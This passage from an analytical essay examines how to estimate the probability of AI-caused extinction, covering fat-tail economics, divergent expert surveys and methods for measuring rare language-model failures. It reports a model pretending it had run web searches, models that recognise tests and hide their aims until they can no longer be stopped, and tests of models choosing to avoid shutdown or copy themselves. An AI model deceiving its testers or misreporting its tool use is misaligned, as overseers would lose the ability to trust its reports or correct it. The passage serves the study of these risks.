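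He then looked for evidence of strong dominance in climate change and did not find it. Data from an Antarctic ice core covering 400,000 years suggested that warming per doubling of carbon dioxide could not exceed about 12°C, which would cut off the tail at that point. He also examined the economic records of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to see how badly societies can fare. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the ten-year periods he studied, but the frequency of larger falls declined fast enough to keep the expected loss finite at normal levels of risk aversion.

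The economic record is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of recessions. It consists of countries that survived, and their worst disasters were mostly wars and collapses in commodity prices. Someone who fears a new kind of disaster would not expect to find it there. Nordhaus concluded only that nobody had yet shown strong tail dominance, and he listed "robotic enslavement" among the other possibilities that should keep analysts alert.

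Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that an unknown spread can produce a fat tail but rejected the assumption that consumption can be infinitely valuable. He argued that having almost nothing to live on usually means death, and that people put a very large but finite value on avoiding death. A finite limit on the value of consumption removes the case for spending nearly everything. Depending on the limit, a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one.

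Pindyck also gave an example of how little we can learn about extremes from ordinary data. He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, one thin-tailed and one fat-tailed, chosen so that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The thin-tailed distribution gives a 0.0045% chance of at least 20°C, while the fat-tailed one gives 1.7%, almost 400 times as much. He knew of no data that could show which was right, and noted that theoretical models could produce either.

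*Testing the dismal theorem* estimated how fat the tail is in published figures for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of three widely used economic models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, where future damage counts for nearly as much as present damage, and a collection of earlier estimates gave the theorem qualified support. Because the test measures how extreme economists' estimates are, it can't show whether the climate itself behaves that way.

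Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to the particulars. Those basic ideas seem the right part to keep for an expected-harm score. The score counts deaths, and a year's deaths can't exceed the 8 billion people alive, so the infinite result does not arise. Counting future generations raises the limit but does not remove it, unless the assessor counts an infinite number of people. In Nordhaus's terms, the score can have at most weak tail dominance.

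Extrapolating from recorded incidents to extinction is still difficult. Suppose that testers record 100 deadly incidents involving an AI model, and that the chance of an incident killing more than x people is x^(−α). They estimate α at 1.2, with a standard error of 0.12, which is about as precise as 100 incidents allow. About one incident in 50 billion would kill everyone if α is one standard error below the estimate, and about one in 12 trillion if it is one standard error above. The same data are therefore consistent with extinction probabilities that differ by a factor of about 240.

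Even that range is based on the assumption that a single rule covers incidents of every size, from one death to 8 billion. Extinction might happen in a completely different way from the incidents in the record, for example if a model had to evade human control first. Counting more incidents would narrow the estimate of α without testing this assumption.

Weitzman thought the problem was worse for some catastrophes than for others. Astronomers have a lot of data on asteroids, and biologists have some reason to expect that natural selection has already tried most of what genetically modified crops could do in the wild. He therefore worried less about both than about climate change. He also lists "runaway computer systems" as a possible disaster but does not analyse them. By his reasoning, the severity of the problem would depend on how much relevant experience and prior knowledge people have,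 and they have little relevant experience of AI-caused extinction.

### Can other evidence do what tests cannot?

Tests and incident records are a small part of what people know about AI, which also includes a good deal about algorithms, companies and governments. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that none of this would settle the probability of an AI catastrophe, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

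The post calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value on the available evidence. It compares a framework to a programming language, since how much code a theory takes to express depends on the language. Under a standard rule from algorithmic information theory, every extra bit of code halves a theory's prior probability. If a theory of catastrophe takes 20 more bits in one language than in another, its prior is about a million times lower in the first language. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits how far apart the priors can be, so the post does not claim that any number is as good as any other.

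According to the post, evidence can't close this gap, because another year without catastrophe fits equally well with a theory in which disaster is coming and one in which it isn't. The likelihood ratio between them is about 1, as it is for a test that a dangerous model always passes. The post claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors.

Clean results leave the tail probability unsettled under some theories of catastrophe but not others. If a theory implies a 1% chance of disaster each year, the probability of a thousand safe years is about one in 23,000, and most people who believed the theory would have to abandon it after seeing them. If the theory implies a chance of one in a million each year, the probability of a thousand safe years is 99.9%, and seeing them would barely affect anyone's opinion. Clean results also settle little if disaster can only happen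 once AI systems pass some level of ability, since the theory predicts that every year before that point will be safe.

One reader objected that the post undervalued ordinary knowledge. Astronomers on a planet that had never been struck could still use physics to work out what a collision with a moon-sized object would do to them. People who argue about AI also rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that others can check. On this view, an ideal reasoner could settle the argument using existing evidence.

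The post's author replied that a lot of evidence is useless unless the rival theories make different predictions about it. The astronomers agree about how gravity works and only need to measure the object's path, but people who disagree about AI disagree about what would cause the catastrophe. If two theories predict everything observed so far equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 no matter how many observations there are.

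The reply is valid, but it doesn't show that the theories predict everything equally well. Even small differences would matter, because a hundred independent observations that each favour one theory by 5% would together favour it by about 130 to 1. Theories of AI risk also disagree about things that researchers can investigate now, such as whether safety training changes a model's aims or only its behaviour under test. It would be surprising if everything people know about AI favoured neither side at all.

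The reader's objection is much stronger for some disagreements than for others. General knowledge might well move someone's estimate of the probability of an eventual AI catastrophe from 50% to 5%. It is harder to see how an assessor could use knowledge of economics or algorithms to determine whether a particular model's chance of causing extinction this year is one in a million or one in a billion. Yet that difference determines whether extinction dominates model A's score.

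*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* also argues that disagreement can last because the same news can push people in opposite directions. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software. One person concludes that AI abilities are outrunning human control and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the news to prompt regulation and lowers theirs.

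This can happen, but it would prevent agreement permanently only if at least half of the evidence widened the gap between people. Suppose two people start 20 bits apart and each new finding changes the gap by one bit. If 40% of findings widen the gap and the rest narrow it, the two will agree after about 100 findings on average. If 49% widen it, they will need about 1,000. The post gives a hypothetical example and does not estimate the actual share of findings that widen the gap, so it does not prove its conclusion that agreement would come far too late to be useful.

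The post's remaining argument is that no finite observation could confirm that humanity has permanently lost its potential, because a recovery might always come later. People who try to define this loss precisely may therefore estimate the probability of different events. This is a fair criticism of many surveys about AI doom, but it doesn't affect the tail term in H, which concerns extinction within a stated period.

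As a remedy, the post recommends looking for precursors, events that rival theories both predict would come before a catastrophe. Its example is an AI system that acquires $100 million worth of illicit computing resources by itself. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on how seeing or not seeing the event should change their estimates.

This could work, but the post is too optimistic in saying that the estimates would converge. Suppose both sides agree that a dangerous model would produce a precursor in half of all realistic opportunities, and a safe model in 1% of them. After ten independent opportunities without a precursor, the odds of danger fall by a factor of about 930. An assessor who started at one in a thousand is now near one in 930,000, and one who started at one in a million is near one in 930 million. Their odds still differ by a factor of a thousand, just as the two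 mechanics' odds still differed by a factor of eleven after the noise.

The assessors' disagreement about p barely affects the score if both their values are small enough. After 17 clean results, even the assessor who started at one in a thousand would have a tail term below model A's 100 counted deaths. But this depends on the agreed one-half chance that a dangerous model would reveal itself in each test. Anyone who expects such a model to hide its intentions until nobody can stop it would put that chance close to zero, and 17 clean results would barely change their estimate.

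## How far apart are the assessors?

Two assessors who start with different tail probabilities can study the same clean tests and stay about as far apart. This would do little harm if they started close together. But since 2022, researchers have asked thousands of AI experts, forecasters and members of the public about AI catastrophe, and their estimates have differed widely. In a 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the skilled forecasters' median. In one experiment, asking the question differently changed the answer by a factor of more than half a million.

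### Recent surveys

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of severity according to how much harm they expected over the next five years.

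The top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths, a threat to humanity's existence, financial losses above $100 billion, the global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state. Assuming no further precautions against AI risks, the experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Their average was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With cost-effective precautions, both averages fell to 12%, and the figure for AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes fell by 8 percentage points to 9%.

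An assessor can't use these figures as p, because the definition of catastrophe is too broad. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year. On that estimate, AI could meet the definition by adding a fifth to one year's losses, without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already did more damage than that.

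The margins of error can also give a false impression of agreement. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. If half the panel had answered 1% and the other half 42%, the average would still be 21.5%, and with a large enough panel the interval would shrink to almost nothing despite the disagreement between the two halves.

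The experts disagreed most about the tail. Their overall expectations clustered around "substantial" harm, which for physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, but the probabilities they gave to catastrophe differed sharply. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks without a historical base rate, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities. In the comments on misalignment, some experts worried that AI systems could already deceive people and that few developers had adopted suitable controls. Others doubted that AI systems have goals at all. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreements as ones "the Delphi method exposes rather than resolves". The main text gives no figures for how far severity estimates moved between rounds.

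A survey from May and June 2026 used a definition closer to extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a standing panel of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The text reports only medians, which don't show how far apart the experts are, but the median for 2030 is more than twelve times higher if progress is fast than if it is slow.

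The panel's forecasts were much closer together for a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance. The median superforecaster, someone who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave it 70%. The public's figure was 35%.

### The 2022 tournament and its sequel

Experts and superforecasters had been much further apart on extinction. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it introduces in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Participants forecast a range of disasters and tried to persuade one another. For AI-caused extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were:

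| By the end of | 88 superforecasters | 29 AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

People usually quote the figures for 2100, where the gap between the two groups is smallest. The gap is largest for the short-term probabilities needed to calculate an expected-harm score for a year of use.

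The experts also disagreed among themselves. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range. Experts are usually closer on ordinary questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%, less than a threefold difference.

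Months of argument in the tournament did little to close the gap, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. To find out why, the institute ran the study described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

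An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. This narrowed the gap to 32-fold, so part of the original disagreement may have been about whether survivors would recover. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the follow-up traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Considering the same argument doesn't seem to bring assessors much closer together either. The reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI all considered its six steps, but their overall estimates still spanned several orders of magnitude.

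Larger surveys show that estimates depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers who took part in a 2023 survey. The researchers were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Among the 1,321 who answered this version of the question, the median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. The Harvard audience answered a slightly different question before the event, and its mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a representative panel, but an organisation that recruits volunteers to assess AI models could easily end up with people like them.

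### Percentages or "1 in X"

Members of the public gave very different estimates of extinction risk from AI depending on how they were asked. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute experiment with 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, participants from the same sample first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then completed the phrase "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million.

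The second answer is 600,000 times lower than the first. With S at 8 billion deaths, the first implies 160 million expected deaths by 2100 and the second about 267. The median for extinction from any cause also fell, from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. titotal attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The lightning example may have lowered the answers. Percentages may also raise them, because people rarely use a percentage below 1 in everyday life. Even if the truth lies between the two medians, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of at least several hundred.

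titotal also describes a habit of treating a high probability as a modest one. An imaginary friend, Ed, knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked whether the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. A person can be ignorant about a subject and still have good reason to think that an event is very unlikely.

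Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the format than the public. But they still have to estimate the probability of something far outside ordinary experience, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that framing has large effects on expert surveys too. An organisation that asks its assessors for p should probably try both formats before trusting either.

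### From a survey to one model's score

These surveys cover the risk from AI as a whole over years or decades, including from systems nobody has built yet, rather than the risk from a particular model. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* who keeps a database of such estimates warns that most aren't directly comparable, because people define the risk differently. To derive p from a survey answer, an assessor has to decide how much of the risk falls in the year in question and how much of that year's risk comes from the model.

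The tournament's medians for 2030 are the best suited to the purpose, because they cover only about eight years. If the risk is the same every year, the superforecasters' figure comes to 1 in 8 million a year and the AI experts' to 1 in 40,000. Suppose that an assessor attributes 1% of the year's risk to each of the two invented models:

| | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
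| Extinction from any AI by 2030 | 1 in a million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Tail probability of one model in one year | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Tail term (deaths) | 10 | 2,000 |
| Score of model A | 110 | 2,100 |
| Score of model B | 1,010 | 3,000 |

Extinction makes up 9% of model A's score in the first column and 95% in the second. Model B looks about nine times as harmful as model A with the superforecasters' figure, which is close to the ratio of counted deaths, but less than one and a half times as harmful with the experts' figure.

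The 1% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If the assessor attributed 10% of the risk to each model, extinction would account for half of model A's score even with the superforecasters' figure. The choice of period also matters. Spreading the experts' 3% for 2100 evenly over the years gives an annual risk about 15 times as high as the one above. The same change raises the superforecasters' annual risk nearly 400-fold, because they think almost all the danger comes after 2030. Two assessors using the same survey could therefore produce very different tail terms.

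### Do the numbers have any basis?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record, and forecasters have none of these for extinction from AI.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by about 20% depending on which records they choose. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They think theory doesn't help either, because the risk from AI depends on technology and governance, which nobody can model the way astronomers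 model asteroids. The reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament were mostly speculation about how a disaster might happen.

That leaves the track record. Superforecasters have a good one in geopolitics, but it might not carry over to a completely different kind of event. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of a better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another common measure, each would need about a trillion.

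Those numbers assume that the two forecast different events, so chance differences between their questions obscure the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough for the logarithmic score, or about a thousand if the events all had a true probability below 1%. An institute could assemble a thousand such questions, so exaggeration at the 1% level isn't as hard to detect as the essay suggests. But the number grows as the probabilities shrink. Detecting a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million would take about 11 million questions about events rarer than that, and model A's score depends on probabilities in that range.

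Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, which encourages forecasters with a wide range of uncertainty to answer near the top of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a note, however, that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the mean of that range. Reporting the mean is less of a problem for expected harm than for other uses, because H is calculated from the mean.

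If policymakers must use some estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. But according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters answering the tournament's shorter-term questions gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later occurred, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Underestimating progress doesn't show that they underestimated the risk of extinction, but it weakens the case for preferring their lower figure.

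Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defended using probabilities even for unique events, because words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, while numbers let people see exactly where they disagree and how their views change. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Hickman also pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too, since they claim restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

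Hickman's main example is an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. One person gives the attack a 1% chance of happening and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. Another gives the attack an 80% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. If the attack happened, Hickman suggests, the first person might raise their catastrophe estimate to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, which would show how differently they see the world.

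The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, gives an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting estimate. This looks like a slip, because Hickman calls the change a tenfold update, which would put the risk after the attack at one in 100,000 and make the numbers consistent. The slip also supports her case, because nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "very unlikely". An organisation could check its assessors the same way, by asking how likely various warning signs are and what p would be after each one.

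Hickman's argument supports forecasting better than it supports putting the forecasts into a score. She says that the exact distribution of people's extinction estimates matters less than identifying warning signs and deciding what level of risk is unacceptable. That may be true for a government choosing what to monitor. But H multiplies the estimate by 8 billion, and consistent assessors can still choose values of p that are thousands of times apart. Assessors can't get a value for p from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument either. Leaving extinction out of model A's score has almost the same effect as setting p well below one in 80 million, and the pair's doubts about track records apply to that figure as well.

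### Does pooling remove the prior?

An organisation might hope to avoid the problem by combining many people's estimates. Suppose that it uses the geometric mean of the odds and that every member of the panel accepts the same likelihood ratio for the evidence. Then:

pooled posterior odds = geometric mean of the members' prior odds × likelihood ratio

The panel gives the same score as a single assessor whose prior is the average of the panel members' priors. Pooling stops any one person from deciding the score, but the organisation still determines the prior by choosing the panel.

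Suppose that every participant in the tournament had given their group's median for extinction by 2030. With 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the pooled estimate would be about 3.7 in a million. With 88 AI experts and 29 superforecasters, it would be about 54 in a million. The organisers would have made the tail term more than 14 times as high by inviting a different mix of people.

Pooling estimates reduces errors that differ from person to person. If each assessor's estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 100, and the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the geometric mean of 100 estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of only about 1.6. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that most forecasters might share the same biases, and averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares. The format experiment suggests how large such a bias can be. Its medians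 came from hundreds of people, and a larger sample would only have measured each median more precisely. Two organisations could each survey a thousand people from the same population and still publish tail terms that differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, because one asked for a percentage and the other asked for "1 in X".

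## How much of the tail can be measured?

Researchers have found ways to estimate the rate of misbehaviour that is too rare to show up in ordinary tests. If these methods worked for catastrophic behaviour, assessors could replace at least part of their guess at p with a measurement.

Measurements of the tail would have to reach very small probabilities. Suppose people send model A 100 billion messages a year and, for now, that a single answer could cause extinction. Model A's dominance threshold of one in 80 million a year then equals one catastrophic answer in 8 quintillion (8 × 10¹⁸). The lowest rate anyone claims to measure by replaying real conversations is about one in 200,000.

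### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They took a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or lying about tool use. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast of how often it would occur after release. The researchers later ran the same check on real traffic to test the forecast.

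Because the conversations are real, they contain few signs of a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the standard test material.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed fault rates across three releases. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a fault that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and pretends to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

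The correlation makes the method look better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Overall, the simulation worked about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. But it gave the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the inaccuracy.

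Simulating conversations would not help much with measuring rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, Model A could do something 500,000 times a year. Simulating more conversations would lower the limit, but even a million replies with no instance of the behaviour would only show that its rate is probably below about three in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling. They acknowledge that this would not help if a new model had abilities that the old conversations gave it no reason to use.

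The method extends beyond chat to AI agents, which can run commands and edit files. Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that testers want to predict, so Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

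Outsiders can also run a version of the test. Estimates made with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. Two panels that disagree about how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chats can therefore check the rate, as long as the misbehaviour is common enough.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

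A test with no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that gets a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They estimate this probability for each test query and use the highest values to predict the maximum in a much larger set of queries.

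Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They base this on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and estimate C and k from the ten highest results in the test.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^-6), and one query in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10^-4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, so one query in 10,000 should reach about one in 460, and one in 100,000 should reach about one in 60. A developer could see from the first 1,000 queries that a serious failure was likely in a larger deployment, even if every answer so far had been harmless.

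Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In most of these experiments, the event was a particular harmful sentence or keyword, because they could read its probability directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they counted any answer that contained the keyword, and the forecasts were still accurate.

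They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the standing instructions that set its role. They then predicted how often instructions would lead to a bad choice, using tests in which none had. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest ones, was typically off by a factor of more than 12,000.

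Jones and colleagues had better evidence about a tail than Pindyck had for the climate, because they could generate the larger set of queries and check which method's predictions were more accurate.

That check covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to model A's 100 billion messages would mean extrapolating by a factor of 100 million. Jones and colleagues think their method could extend to billions of queries, since this requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. But in one of their experiments the forecasts were too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further. They also assume that queries after release resemble those in the test, although they note that attackers may change their approach and users may find new uses for a model.

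### Making rare answers common

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to estimate the probability that a single query gets a harmful answer. They use importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. Instead of waiting for the original model to give a harmful answer, they collect answers from an altered version that gives them more often, and then correct for the alteration:

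estimated probability = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

The sum covers k answers from the altered model. For each answer x, h(x) is 1 if a judging model labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and Q(x) is the same probability for the altered model.

Suppose testers take 500 answers from the altered model, and 250 are harmful, each 5,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. Each one then counts as 1/5,000 of a harmful answer, so the original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is 250 / 5,000 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, if testers had taken 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

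Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per query and matched those results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That supports the method for probabilities down to about one in 10,000. The formula also gave much smaller figures, such as five in a trillion for one question to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, but 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to check a figure that small.

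The experiments also showed that a short test can rank models in the wrong order. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models. When they took only each model's most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, Llama had complied at least once with 74.0% of them and Qwen with 63.9%. Llama looked safer until about 1,000 attempts per request. Further testing corrected the ranking without anyone having to choose a prior.

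When researchers rephrased a question to Phi-4 without changing its meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a factor of about 300 million. Testers therefore can't infer much about a year of use from an estimate for one query. They also need to know what people will ask and how they will phrase it.

The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, so most outsiders could not apply it to a commercial model. Its results depend on the judging model, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could do harm that the judge fails to detect.

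### Reaching an extreme in stages

RareTrap, a method that Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It breaks a small probability into larger ones that are easier to estimate:

P(extreme) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(extreme | last stage)

In one experiment, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an extremely long answer, defined as at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments). They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest answers, all of at least 878 tokens. They varied these prompts to get a new set that also met this minimum, and the longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,719 tokens. The next stage raised the minimum to 8,118, and about a third of the answers in the final set reached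 20,000. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The process took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have found only one or two such answers.

The two events in the study, overlong answers and endless repetition, waste computing power but are otherwise mostly harmless. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four cases, and RareTrap's average estimate fell within the margin of error each time. They do not claim accuracy for events much rarer than those they could check.

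RareTrap also shows how much a tail estimate can depend on the choice of prompts. It generates prompts at random using a second model's vocabulary, and changing the second model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. An Nvidia model gave overlong answers to 54.5% of one set of prompts and 0.93% of another. Neither figure is a forecast of what would happen with real users, and Eshra and colleagues do not claim that it is. Two assessors who disagreed about which prompts were realistic could get very different results from the same model, although each could reproduce the other's result.

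Working in stages also requires a scale that leads gradually to the event. Output length is such a scale, because a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a good starting point for finding one that produces 20,000. But a model that would seize control if it could might behave perfectly until it had the chance, so testers would have no slightly worse behaviour to select at each stage.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has found

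*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes a way to find such a model without seeing it fail. The centre wants to calculate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from the network's internal workings.

One of its examples is a system that flags an action as catastrophic when 20 internal quantities are all unusually large. If each is large for one input in 100, and they vary independently, all 20 will be large for one input in 10⁴⁰. No feasible amount of sampling would find such an input. But this estimate relies heavily on independence. If something that occurs in one input in a million made all 20 quantities large, the true probability would be at least one in a million.

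The centre describes a similar problem with its own early methods, which analyse a network one layer at a time. For example, a network might work out the same complicated yes-or-no question twice and check whether the answers match, which they always do. A method that no longer has the information about how the network computed the first answer may treat the two answers as independent coin flips and estimate a 50% chance of a match.

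If the approach worked, it could provide strong evidence about whether a model is deceptive, which clean tests do not. A deceptive model might recognise almost every test and behave well, but it would presumably make a mistake occasionally. Its probability of catastrophic behaviour under test would then be higher than an honest model's, even if both were too low for any tester to observe a failure. Even a rough estimate of this probability would tell the two apart, with a likelihood ratio far from 1.

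So far the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme has worked only for very simple networks. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defined the problem and studied it in small language models. ARC acknowledged that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling. In 2025 it made outperforming random sampling its main goal (*ARC progress update*, 2025).

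The Alignment Research Center reached that goal for one type of network in May 2026. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* concerns simple, untrained networks whose internal settings are random numbers. If a given amount of computation lets ordinary sampling examine N inputs, sampling is almost useless for probabilities far below 1/N. With the same computation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with an error of less than 30%. The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), compares several methods for probabilities below 1/N. The new method did best, and ordinary sampling did worst, worse even than always answering zero.

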